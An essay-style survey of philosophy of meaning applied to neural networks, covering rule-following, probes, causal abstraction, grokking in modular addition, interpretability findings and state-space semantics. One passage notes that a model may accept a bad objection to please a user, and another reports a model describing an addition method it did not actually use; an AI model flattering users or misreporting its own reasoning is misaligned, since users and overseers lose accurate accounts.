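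These results are weaker evidence about the leading systems, which are much larger than the models that Ma and Coda-Forno and their colleagues trained. The results also all concern facts that a model has to retrieve from its weights. Berglund and colleagues found that if "A is B" appears in a model's context, the model can infer "B is A". A model that writes out its reasoning could therefore recall who Tom Cruise's mother is and then reverse the sentence, although it would need some reason to think of Tom Cruise.

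For a functional-role theorist, the step from "A is B" to "B is A" is part of what the sentence means. The models can take that step when the sentence is in the prompt, so the test shows that they often cannot recall the sentence when they need it, not that they lack the inference. People have milder versions of this trouble, like students who can translate a French word into English but cannot translate it back. The failure fits a theory that training creates one-way links better than a theory that a model stores each fact once, but one-way links alone do not explain why the models succeed when the sentence is in the prompt.

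### Whether models follow rules

Janović and Babič distinguish three ways in which behaviour can fit a rule:

- *Explicit* rule-following: the system knows that the rule is the right one and applies it.
- *Implicit* rule-following: the system follows the rule but does not know that it does.
- *Apparent* rule-following: the system merely behaves as if it followed the rule.

They set explicit rule-following aside, because people seldom speak by following explicit rules either, and ask whether a language model follows rules implicitly. It seems to by Horwich's standard, which is that an ideal law explains how a word is used. Training on so many sentences could build the law of use for "red" into the model. But the Earth's orbit also fits a law, and nobody thinks the Earth is following a rule.

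Horwich considered also requiring a rule-follower to be able to correct itself by acting against its first inclination, though he doubted that this was necessary. Janović and Babič argue that language models largely lack this ability and revise an answer only when a user prompts them to. They suggest that training may correct a model in advance, so that it usually avoids breaking the rule. But a child also learns to notice violations and respond to them.

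This claim does not hold for the reasoning models released since late 2024. These models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and they often reject an earlier step and try another approach without being asked. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that one of its models developed this behaviour during reinforcement learning, although the rewards depended only on correct answers and the required format. Models that write programs also revise them after a test fails.

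Kelly notes that a model's activations sometimes represent an answer before the model writes the steps that supposedly lead to it, so the written steps may be a justification after the fact. But if a model calculates 115, rejects it because it forgot to carry, and ends with 125, it has changed its output without the prompt that Janović and Babič thought necessary.

By their own test, the case for implicit rule-following is now stronger than they allowed, but self-correction alone is not sufficient. A thermostat corrects the temperature of a room, and a model whose rewards favoured adding without carrying could learn to "correct" 125 to 115. Self-correction shows that a system compares its answers with some standard, but that standard could be wrong.

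### Taking part in norms

Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, requires more than self-correction. He distinguishes *norm conformance*, which is behaviour that matches a standard, from *norm participation*, which is treating the standard as a reason that speakers can offer, request or challenge. If someone says "There is a tiger" and a friend answers that tigers have stripes and this animal has spots, both are treating the use of "tiger" as something a speaker has to justify.

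Conversation contains a lot of this. Schlangen cites research in which about half of the attempts to communicate by children aged twelve to eighteen months led to some kind of repair, as adults and children sorted out what the child meant. Adults also argue about words they already understand. In 1893 the United States Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were fruit or vegetables for tax purposes, and chose vegetables.

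Schlangen argues that accuracy could remove a model's need to justify or repair anything only if there were a single correct standard that its training data could supply. Words like "weed" have no such standard, because gardeners disagree about which plants are weeds, and if they settle the matter, they do so by giving reasons.

Schlangen was writing about models of GPT-3's generation, which mostly continued whatever text they received. He thought a system would come closer to meaningful language if it kept a coherent set of norms, used them to explain itself and responded to correction. Current models do some of this. A model asked why a plant is a weed can give a reason, defend it and withdraw it after a good objection. It may also accept a bad objection, which suggests it has learned to agree with people as well as to weigh reasons. Its weights usually stay fixed after training, so a correction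 in one conversation does not affect the next unless the system stores a note of it.

Schlangen also says that a system cannot take responsibility for its claims, since it cannot "suffer the consequences", and that the organisation behind it must do so instead. *Asymmetric Communication* makes this its central point. It argues that a model's output prompts people to keep track of commitments, which Brandom calls keeping score, but that the model keeps no score itself. On its account, only people enforce correctness and bear accountability, and an output that nobody reads has no standing in the conversation. It claims that all of this holds however capable the model becomes.

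A model can do part of what scorekeeping involves. If a user mentions walking their dog and an hour later denies owning one, the model can detect the contradiction and respond with a question about which claim is true. *Asymmetric Communication* would count this only as a causal ability. To have a commitment in its sense, a speaker must belong to a practice in which others can challenge and sanction the speaker, and the speaker bears the consequences. No behaviour could prove that a model belongs to such a practice, and the paper's argument excludes behavioural evidence by design.

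This makes the position difficult to refute but less informative about the models, because it concerns the status that people give them, which people could change. *Asymmetric Communication* leaves open whether future institutions might give artificial systems a place in the practice. The argument is convincing about responsibility, since a company that uses a model to answer its customers should be responsible for the model's mistakes. It is less convincing about meaning. A small child can say something true without being accountable for it as an adult is, and adults do not usually conclude that the child's words mean nothing.

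A different challenge is that people may follow norms much as language models produce text. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose that people act by completing patterns, in effect answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" Explicit norms, such as laws, work through what the person currently has in mind. Implicit norms, such as how close to stand to a stranger, have become part of long-term memory, and people often cannot state them.

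Unlike behaviourism, this theory explains norms without assuming that people try to obtain rewards. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour, but argue that pattern completion can explain those effects too. They defend the theory largely by appealing to its simplicity, rather than to direct evidence that brains contain something like a language model.

If they are right, no one can dismiss a model's rule-following merely because it works by prediction, since the same objection would apply to people. But their account starts with individuals who have already absorbed a culture. It also identifies norms by patterns of approval and disapproval, so it faces the same objection as Brandom's account of sanctions, that a community can punish a speaker who is right.

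## Finding functional roles inside a neural network

A model's training does not determine what procedure it has learned, so researchers have to look for functional roles among its internal states. Piantadosi and Hill give the example of the logical symbol AND. A state in a network plays the role of "and" only if combining it with two states for "true" produces the state for "true", while combining it with one for "true" and one for "false" produces the state for "false". The particular numbers that make up the states don't matter, just as it doesn't matter what a chess piece is made of.

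It would be easier to ask a model questions and study its answers, but two systems can give identical answers by different steps. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a puzzle that psychologists have used to test children and other animals. The player sees two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether the shapes are related in the same way as the faces. For a diamond, a square, a smile and a frown the answer is yes, because the shapes differ and so do the faces. For a diamond, a square and two smiles the answer is no. A player could use either of these methods:

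- *Stepwise*: compare the shapes, compare the faces, then compare the two results.
- *Direct*: compare the shapes but do nothing with the result, and go from all four pictures to the answer in a single step.

Both methods always give the right answer. But only the stepwise player has a state that depends on the faces alone and affects the answer. We might describe that state as the thought that the faces match. We could not tell which player has that thought from even a complete list of the answers each would give.

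### What a probe can show

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. To test whether a model's activations distinguish nouns from verbs, they record the activations for many words, train the probe on some of the words to predict "noun" or "verb", and test it on the rest. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses this method to test whether activations reflect facts in a story, such as that a chest is now empty.

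Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, connects probes with the mathematical theory of information. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before anyone looks at the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the words are nouns and half are verbs, H(Z) is one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. No probe can have an average loss lower than H(Z | h). If a probe's average loss is 0.2 bits, at most 0.2 bits of uncertainty remain, so the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether a word is a noun.

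Some of this work makes a strong assumption, described in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. This standard for representation is too easy to meet. Smoke carries information about fire, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes, but nobody thinks smoke makes statements about fire. A probe could also predict perfectly whether the direct player's shapes match, although that comparison never affects the player's answer.

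### Information, use and error

Harding therefore proposes three conditions for calling a pattern of activations a representation of a property:

- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

She illustrates the need for them with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Suppose that BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. The suggestion makes sense only if BERT has some state that normally distinguishes nouns from verbs, affects how BERT classifies the sentence, and is wrong in this case.

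To test whether a system uses the information in its activations, researchers have to change the activations so that they no longer carry it, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the system does worse. Removing the information is difficult because nobody knows exactly how the later layers read it. Harding therefore requires the change to reduce what every plausible probe could recover, and suggests favouring simple, linear probes. It is also hard to leave everything else unchanged, because the same activations carry information about other properties. Suppose a model has to fill the gap in "The man with the children … at us" and prefers "waves" to "wave". If it relies on a record of which nouns are singular, deleting that record should make the two verbs about equally likely. But if the deletion also damages the model's record of which noun is the subject, the result doesn't show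 which record mattered.

"Use" is a condition on functional role because it concerns how a state affects later states and the output. "Information" mostly concerns what causes the state. Together, the two conditions cover much of what a naturalist means by a role, and Harding intends conceptual-role theorists to be able to adopt them. She applies the conditions to one task at a time, so a state might represent a noun's number in the task of choosing a verb but not in other tasks.

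*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the condition about error because a mostly inaccurate representation can still lead to success. A speedometer that always reads five miles an hour too fast may keep a driver safely under the limit. This shows that an error need not cause a failure, but not that a state could represent something without being able to get it wrong. If a state could never be wrong, it is hard to see what calling it right would add.

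### Matching a whole procedure

A successful intervention on one state shows that the state matters, but a functional role consists of many connections. Geiger and colleagues defend a method called causal abstraction, which tests a whole procedure at once. Researchers write down the proposed steps, pair each step with a part of the network, and check whether changing that part has the same effect as changing the step would.

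In the puzzle, they could run the system on one set of pictures and replace part of its activity with activity recorded from another set. Take these two sets:

| Pictures | Shapes | Faces | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, square, smile, smile | differ | match | no |
| Diamond, diamond, smile, frown | match | differ | no |

Suppose the system is given the pictures in the top row, and the researchers insert the result of comparing faces from the bottom row. A stepwise system now has "differ" for both shapes and faces, so its answer should change to yes, although the pictures have not changed. A direct system has no separate comparison of faces. Only the step that produces the answer depends on the faces, and inserting the result of that step from the bottom row leaves the answer at no. The intervention distinguishes two systems that give the same answer to every ordinary question.

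Geiger and colleagues report that a network trained on a puzzle of this kind matches the stepwise method. They found the match only after rotating the space of activations, which is like describing a position on a diagonal street by the distance along the street instead of the distances north and east. Pairing steps with groups of units had not revealed it. The state that represents matching faces is therefore a direction that runs across many units.

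Rotation is a simple redescription, but researchers could use much more complex ones. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that if any redescription is allowed, then under mild conditions a network that solves a task implements every procedure for solving it. The same network would then count as solving the task both step by step and directly. Regularists face a similar problem in the gerrymandering objection.

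Geiger and colleagues accept that the network implements all these procedures in a minimal sense, but they say that only some of them explain what it does, because a good explanation also predicts what will happen in new cases. Suppose that a child who has mastered the puzzle with faces can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she uses the stepwise method, she should be able to solve the puzzle with arrows in place of faces. An artificial redescription, made to fit the cases already tested, gives no reason to expect this. This is a good reply, since researchers cannot choose which predictions come true, but it makes the choice of a role depend partly on which new cases they want to predict.

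### A network that adds on a clock

The best-known learned procedure that researchers have worked out in detail belongs to a small network that adds whole numbers on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. On this clock, 68 + 57 is 12, because 125 is 12 more than a full turn.

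There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on 30 per cent of them. It soon memorised these but did badly on the rest. It began to answer nearly all the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Machine-learning researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. To add a and b, it does the following:

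1. It turns each number into an angle, wa or wb, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, and it records the sine and cosine of each angle.
2. It combines them to get the sine and cosine of w(a + b), using rules such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1 if c is the right answer and is smaller otherwise.
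4. It repeats this for five values of k, which are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the results.

The table shows how four possible answers to 68 + 57 would score if all five values of k counted equally. (In the network some count for more than others.)

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
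| 13 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 20 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.49 | −0.97 | −0.80 | 0.18 | −0.43 |

One value of k would not be enough in practice. With k = 14 alone, the wrong answer 20 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. The other values of k separate the two.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. The answers got noticeably worse when they removed any of the five frequencies from the output, and better when they removed everything else, which reduced the loss by 70 per cent. When they deleted the ten directions in the activations that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability. They also replaced 433 of the 512 hidden units with formulas built from sines and cosines, and the accuracy did not change.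 These tests show that the activations carry the angles, that the network uses them, and that the steps fit together as the researchers proposed.

The history of the training also shows how little the answers reveal. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes the network continued to fail on new sums, but it was already building the mechanism for adding angles. The researchers could see this by deleting everything except the five frequencies and measuring how well the remainder did. The sudden improvement came later, as the network lost its memorised answers. (Training included a rule that steadily shrinks the weights, which favours a compact method over a long list.)

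*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes work by Zhong and colleagues, who gave the method above the name "clock". They found that some networks learn to do the same sums by another method, the "pizza", and that a single network can use several methods in parallel.

Researchers may also fail to find a role in a network because they describe the network in the wrong terms. Earlier studies of networks that multiply on a clock found a confusing mixture of nearly all the frequencies, which suggested that networks multiply in a less intelligible way than they add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the confusion came from how the studies described the numbers. On a clock with 113 hours, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3. To multiply 9 by 27, or 3² by 3³, one can add the exponents and get 3⁵, which is 243, or 17 on the clock. When the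 paper describes numbers by their exponents, only a few frequencies matter, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents.

### Addition in large language models

Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more circuits for harder tasks. Later research on language models found some of the same mathematics in a less tidy form. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three medium-sized models represent a number as a position on a helix, or spiral. The height reflects the number's size, and the position around the spiral repeats at intervals such as ten and a hundred.

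Nikankin and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that models instead do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, such as a unit that favours answers within a certain range. The two accounts may be compatible, because a unit that favours answers ending in 5 could be one of these rules of thumb and also part of a wave that repeats every ten numbers.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features of the model's activity estimate the size of the answer, while others use the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ends in 5. The model combines the two results and answers 95. The features for 6 and 9 also become active in other kinds of text, such as references to academic journals, where adding a volume number to a starting year gives the year of publication.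 This is better evidence that the features have a general role than any number of correct sums, because the same mechanism works in texts that contain no plus sign.

### Plus, quus and faulty mechanisms

The network that adds modulo 113 is a real case of the kind Kripke's sceptic imagined. It matches ordinary addition when the total is below 113, so someone who tested it only on small sums could not tell the difference. But its internal structure arranges numbers around a circle with 113 places, and anyone who found that circle could predict, without testing the network, that it would give 12 for 68 + 57.

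Researchers can therefore use the mechanism to answer one version of the sceptic's question: which of several functions, all consistent with the answers so far, will the system compute? This matters because Quine raised the same doubt about the unstated rules that linguists attribute to speakers. The worry about finite dispositions doesn't arise for this network, since there are only 12,769 possible questions and researchers can check them all.

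But suppose that damage to a few weights makes the network answer 5 to 68 + 57 and leaves its other answers correct. Like the calculator that fails to carry, the network is either a faulty adding machine or a perfect machine for a slightly different function, depending on how we describe it. Geiger and colleagues discuss this problem for networks that nearly match a procedure. They suggest that the procedure without exceptions may be simpler and predict better, or that a larger system around the network may treat the odd answer as an error and push the network away from it.

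Neither suggestion gives a general standard of correctness. Adding without carrying is simpler than adding properly, but people who never carry still get their sums wrong. A larger system can also correct a network towards the wrong answer, as teachers sometimes do with pupils. In the experiment, the researchers' intentions set the standard, as the makers' intentions did for the calculator. The right answer to 68 + 57 was 12 because the researchers had decided to train the network on addition around a clock. If they had wanted ordinary sums, the same mechanism would have been faulty.

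### Tacit knowledge

Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge of rules in Martin Davies's sense, which has three requirements:

- *Semantic description*: the inputs and outputs have meanings.
- *Causal systematicity*: if many steps from input to output share a pattern, one internal process is responsible for all of them. For example, a single process leads from every question about where the Eiffel Tower is to "Paris".
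- *Syntactic structure*: the inputs that share the pattern also share some physical feature that sets off the process.

A network that had memorised each question about the Eiffel Tower separately would give the same answers, but it would fail the test of causal systematicity.

Davies thought that neural networks with distributed representations could not meet the requirement of syntactic structure. The word "coffee" produces slightly different patterns of activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the phrases share no identical feature that could trigger the same process. Budding replies that language models place inputs with similar meanings close together in the space of activations, and that this closeness is enough. Her reply works only if the same process handles inputs that are close together, and researchers have to intervene on the network to find out whether it does.

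Budding's evidence comes from experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues in 2022. They disrupted a model's activations until it no longer completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and then restored the activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. Certain middle layers mattered most. The researchers then altered the weights in one of these layers so that the model put the tower in Rome. The change usually carried over to other ways of asking the question and usually left unrelated facts unchanged. If the model had stored each sentence separately, changing one would not have changed its paraphrases.

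Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Another group, led by Peter Hase, found that edits at other layers worked about as well as edits at the layers the restoration method picked out. The method may therefore not show where a model stores a fact, and the fact may be spread over several layers. This weakens the claim about location more than the claim that the model has a common process, since paraphrases still change together.

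The Eiffel Tower's location is also a fact about Paris, not part of what "Eiffel Tower" means. A test closer to functional-role semantics would alter a model's state for "red" and check whether this also changed how likely the model is to infer "coloured" and to rule out "green".

### Mechanisms that work like symbols

Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that a network could work with the parts of a thought unless it implemented a system of symbols. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for something like symbols in a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model from Meta. They gave it patterns of arbitrary words. After "dax fep dax" and "wug lom wug", for example, the model should complete "tiv bim" with "tiv".

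A mechanism that only copies earlier sequences would fail here, because "tiv bim" has not appeared before. Yang and colleagues found attention heads that do three jobs. Some heads in the early layers turn each word into something like a variable, so that "dax fep dax" becomes A B A. Heads in the middle layers use the earlier examples to predict that the next variable is A. Later heads find "tiv", the word that A stands for in the current example. The researchers tested this by reading the heads' activity and by intervening on them.

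The result matters to the argument about systematicity because nobody designed the variables into the model, whereas Smolensky designed the roles into his network. A state that stands for "the first word, whatever it is" also has a functional role that no particular word has. But a mechanism that handles three-word patterns does not show that the model uses variables to handle every sentence, and models can still fail on other problems with the same structure.

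Most of these findings share that limitation because each explains only one ability. Kelly mentions a well-known analysis of how the language model GPT-2 Small keeps track of who receives something in a sentence. The model uses 26 attention heads in seven groups for this task, which a child finds trivial. He remarks that a complete list of such circuits would not be a theory of the whole system, just as a parts list is not a theory of an engine. This is a serious gap for a holist, who thinks that the content of one state depends on its links to many or all of the others, because the circuits found so far give only a small part of any state's role.

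### States that a model can put into words

When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, as textbooks teach. The researchers had found a different method in the model's activations. In Sellars's terms, the model's addition was pattern-governed. It could state a rule for adding, but it had not obeyed that rule in reaching the answer.

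Some internal states affect a model's reports about itself. Jack Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the pattern of activity that went with a particular concept, added the pattern to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.1, reported an unusual thought and named the concept about a fifth of the time. The conversation contained no clue to the concept, so these reports depended on the added activity.

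In Sellars's myth, Jones credits Dick with the ability to report his own thoughts only once Dick is fairly reliable. One success in five falls well short of that, but it is enough to show that the link exists. A state that a model can report has a larger functional role than one it cannot, because it also affects what the model says about itself. It is less clear what makes a report correct. Lindsey could mark the reports right or wrong because he had named each pattern after the concept in the text that produced it.

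## Comparing roles between speakers and between networks

Researchers who find a state with the role of "red" in one network may want to know whether another network has a state with the same role. Functional-role theorists face a similar problem with people. They identify a word's meaning with its role, so they have to explain how two speakers can mean the same thing by a word when no two speakers draw exactly the same inferences.

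### One different belief

Suppose Ann and Bill agree about everything except whales, which Ann thinks are mammals and Bill thinks are fish. If every link counts towards a word's meaning, they mean different things by "whale". They also mean different things by "fish", because Bill links "fish" to "whale" in a way that Ann doesn't. "Fish" is linked to "water", and "water" to "rain", so the difference spreads until Ann and Bill share no meanings.

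This is the main objection to holism, the view that all these links count. If holism has this consequence, Ann cannot correct Bill's sentence "Whales are fish" by saying "Whales are not fish". Her sentence doesn't contradict his, because neither noun means the same for both of them. In *Holism* (1992), Jerry Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore argued that communication, language learning and scientific progress would all be impossible if holism were true.

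### Roles that do not combine

Fodor and Lepore also argued that meanings combine in a way that inferential roles do not. Anyone who understands "brown" and "cow" can understand "brown cow" without learning anything more. But suppose Ann thinks brown cows are dangerous, although she is not afraid of cows in general or of brown things in general. She will infer "It is dangerous" from "It is a brown cow". This inference is part of the role that "brown cow" has for her, but it comes from her belief about brown cows rather than from the role of "brown" or the role of "cow". If the meaning of the phrase depends only on its words and their arrangement, and its role depends on something more, then its meaning is not its role.

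One reply is that only some links fix meaning. Ann may infer "It is brown", "It is a cow" and "It is an animal" from "It is a brown cow", and these inferences come from the words. If only links of this kind count, her fear of brown cows doesn't affect what she means, and the disagreement about whales doesn't spread through the whole vocabulary.

But the reply requires a way to separate the links that fix meaning from those that reflect beliefs about the world. Quine denied that this could be done, and Fodor and Lepore agreed with him. Sellars would have a further difficulty, because he let laws of nature contribute to meaning. If it were a law that brown cows are dangerous, the inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" would be part of what "brown cow" means, even though it isn't part of the meaning of either word.

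### Settling for similarity

Many functional-role theorists, including Harman and Block, have settled for similarity of meaning, as Sellars did when he compared "oder" with "or". On this view, Ann and Bill mean very similar things by "whale", since both apply the word to the same animals and agree that these animals are large and live in the sea.

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that similarity cannot replace sameness. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but if "dead" applied to anyone in a similar state, "Nixon is dead" could have been true while Nixon was alive. Manufacturers make imitation diamonds as much like real ones as they can, but a person who wants a diamond will not be satisfied with an imitation.

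They also made an argument about translation. A translator has a finite set of rules for infinitely many sentences, and so must build translations of sentences from translations of words. If the translated words are only similar in meaning to the originals, the sentences may not be similar. A cat is like a leopard because both are felines, and a leopard is like an explosion because both are dangerous, but a cat isn't much like an explosion.

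The examples of Nixon and the diamonds are convincing objections to a theory that gives each word an approximate meaning. But a similarity theorist can give "dead" one exact meaning in Ann's language and another in Bill's, and use similarity only to compare the two. Ann's sentence about Nixon is then true only if he is dead, and her wish for a diamond is a wish for a real one. The argument about translation is harder to answer, because translation compares one speaker's words with another's.

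Fodor and Lepore had a more basic objection, that people need shared concepts to measure similarity. Suppose Ann believes that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and Bill has never heard of Guadalajara. To work out how much this reduces the similarity between their concepts of Nebraska, a theorist has to count the links they share. Both infer "It is in America" from "It is in Nebraska", but this is a shared link only if they mean the same thing by "America". If they only mean similar things by it, the theorist must measure that similarity too, using the links from "America" to other words.

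### Concepts as regions in a space

Neural networks seemed to offer a solution, because researchers can measure how similar activations are without first deciding what the activations mean. Paul Churchland, the philosopher who did most to develop this idea, had earlier defended a *network theory of meaning* in *Scientific Realism and the Plasticity of Mind* (1979). In that theory, the network consists of sentences, and a word gets its meaning from its place among the sentences a speaker accepts.

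Churchland imagined beings whose eyes respond to heat, so that hot things look to them as white things look to us. If the sensation fixed the meaning, we should translate their word for hot things as "white". But they believe that these things can burn them and will warm whatever is nearby, so "hot" is a better translation.

By the end of the 1980s Churchland had moved his account of meaning from sentences to network activations. A network layer with three units produces three numbers for each input, and these can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space. Training tends to bring the points for inputs that the network treats alike close together. On the new theory, which Fodor and Lepore named *state-space semantics*, a concept is a region of this space. A network that recognises faces might have a region for Mary's face, and photographs of Mary would produce points inside it. Churchland's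 illustration used three dimensions for faces, but he thought the human face space probably has at least twenty.

The new theory keeps the holism of the old one, since what a region represents depends on its position among the other regions. Churchland identified a scientific theory with a space shaped by learning. The Japanese article *チャーチランドの神経計算論的理論観* ("Churchland's neurocomputational view of theories") explains that one person's space for the heavens might have the earth at the centre, and another's the sun. It also gives his example of seeing what looks like a piece of string sticking out of a bush and realising that it is a mouse's tail. The sight activates the person's typical pattern for a mouse, and this activation is their understanding of what they see.

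Fodor and Lepore replied that the old problems recurred in geometrical form. Whether two faces are close together depends on the choice of dimensions. Replacing nose width with the weight of the face's owner would make different faces neighbours. Ann and Bill can compare positions only if their spaces have the same dimensions, but Ann's has a dimension for distance from Guadalajara that Bill's lacks.

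Fodor and Lepore also asked what gives the dimensions their own content. If an apple's place in the space depends partly on a dimension for redness, something must make that dimension stand for redness. If that were its position in another space, the same question would arise about the dimensions of that space. According to Fodor and Lepore, Churchland answered that the dimensions get their content from causal relations with things in the world. They then asked why the concept of a dog should not get its content from dogs in the same way, without a space.

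Frege's argument about "table salt" and "sodium chloride" gives Churchland a partial answer. The two expressions differ in content although the same substance causes both, so he has a reason to keep positions as well as causes in his account of content. But this does not help Ann and Bill compare their positions.

### Comparing distances

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed comparing distances instead of dimensions. They presented the same items to two networks and measured the distances between the items' activations within each network. If the two sets of distances correlate, the spaces have a similar structure, even if their dimensions differ in kind or number.

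Here is a small example. Networks A and B both receive three colour samples. A has two hidden units and B has three.

| Sample | Activations in A | Activations in B |
|---|---|---|
| Orange | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Red | (3, 0) | (4, 7, 7) |
| Green | (0, 4) | (9, 5, −7) |

The activations look quite different, and no unit in B corresponds to a unit in A. The distance between two samples is the square root of the sum of the squared differences for each unit. For orange and red in B, this is √(3² + 6² + 6²) = 9.

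| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| Orange and red | 3 | 9 |
| Orange and green | 4 | 12 |
| Red and green | 5 | 15 |

Every distance in B is three times the corresponding distance in A, so the correlation is 1, the highest possible value. The difference in scale does not affect the correlation, and neither does shifting, rotating or reflecting a whole space, because that leaves its distances unchanged.

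Suppose that network C is like B except that orange and red are swapped. Its distances, in the order of the table, are 9, 15 and 12, and its correlation with A is 0.5. Three samples are too few to make this correlation reliable. *m* samples give *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances, so Laakso and Cottrell's 627 samples gave 196,251.

Their samples were measurements of the light from coloured surfaces, which the networks learned to classify as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. Laakso and Cottrell supplied the measurements in four codes, which they compared to the sense organs of different species:

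- *Real*: twelve numbers between 0 and 1, for the light at twelve wavelengths.
- *Binary*: the same twelve numbers, each written as eight zeros and ones.
- *Gaussian*: the same twelve numbers, each spread over five units that respond most strongly to different values.
- *Sequential*: only the sample's place in a list from 1 to 627. The list was in order of colour, so even this code carried some information about the category.

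In one experiment every network had three hidden units, and Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each code, starting from different random weights. In the other they used only the real and sequential codes (this time with all 61 wavelengths in the real code) and varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. The rest gave these results:

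| Networks compared | Correlation between distances |
|---|---|
| Same code, three hidden units | above 0.87 |
| Real, binary and Gaussian codes with one another | above 0.8 |
| Real code, three to ten hidden units | 0.934 on average |
| Sequential code, three to ten hidden units | 0.934 on average |
| Real code with sequential code, second experiment | about 0.3 |

In the second experiment, distances among hidden activations correlated with distances among inputs at an average of only 0.232 for the real code and 0.333 for the sequential one, so the networks had not simply copied their inputs.

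These results are good evidence that networks of different sizes can arrive at nearly the same structure. The evidence about different input codes is weaker. The real and Gaussian inputs already correlated at nearly 1, so the agreement between the networks trained on them isn't surprising. The binary inputs correlated with both at about 0.6, which makes the agreement of those networks more informative. But the real and sequential networks in the second experiment hardly agreed, although they had learned the same five categories. Laakso and Cottrell thought that shorter training was the likely reason. If so, two networks can sort samples into the same categories before they place them at similar distances from one another.

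Churchland welcomed the experiment as a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore, but they objected that he had confused two kinds of space. Each dimension of a *neural* space is the activity of one neuron, while each dimension of a *semantic* space is a property, such as distance from Guadalajara, that a person takes a thing to have. Laakso and Cottrell had shown how creatures with different numbers of neurons could be in similar brain states, but Fodor and Lepore had asked how people with different beliefs could have similar concepts.

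To show the difference, they imagined that Bill thinks of rocks only as hard or soft, black or white, and heavy or light. Ann agrees with him on all three but has a further dimension for how alive things are, and she thinks rocks are more alive than turtles. Rocks have the same position on Bill's three dimensions in both spaces, but Ann and Bill hardly have the same concept of a rock.

The example works against Churchland's earlier suggestion of comparing spaces by finding the smaller one inside the larger, but it works less well against Laakso and Cottrell's method, which uses the distances in each whole space. Ann's extra dimension lengthens some distances, such as the one between rocks and turtles, and leaves others the same as in Bill's space, so the correlation would normally fall below 1. The method can therefore detect a difference in belief, if beliefs affect the distances.

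However, Fodor and Lepore are right that someone has to argue that distances between activations correspond to content. People's different histories affect their concepts, which Fodor and Lepore called the collateral information problem. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* examines Churchland's use of the experiment in relation to this problem. Laakso and Cottrell's networks had very similar histories, since they all learned the same categories from the same 627 samples.

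### Whether large models converge

Today's models differ much more in design and training. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that they are nevertheless converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are shadows of the same world, so models that learn from either should come to reflect that world.

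Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks were also more like one another. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the nearest pictures in the vision model's space. For its caption, they found the nearest captions in the language model's space, then counted how many picture-caption pairs the two groups shared. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its groups overlapped with those of the vision models. Huh and colleagues suggest that each new task rules out some ways of representing the data, so fewer remain as models learn to do more. They also note that this process is limited because different senses carry different information. Touch, for example, can convey a thing's shape but not its colour.

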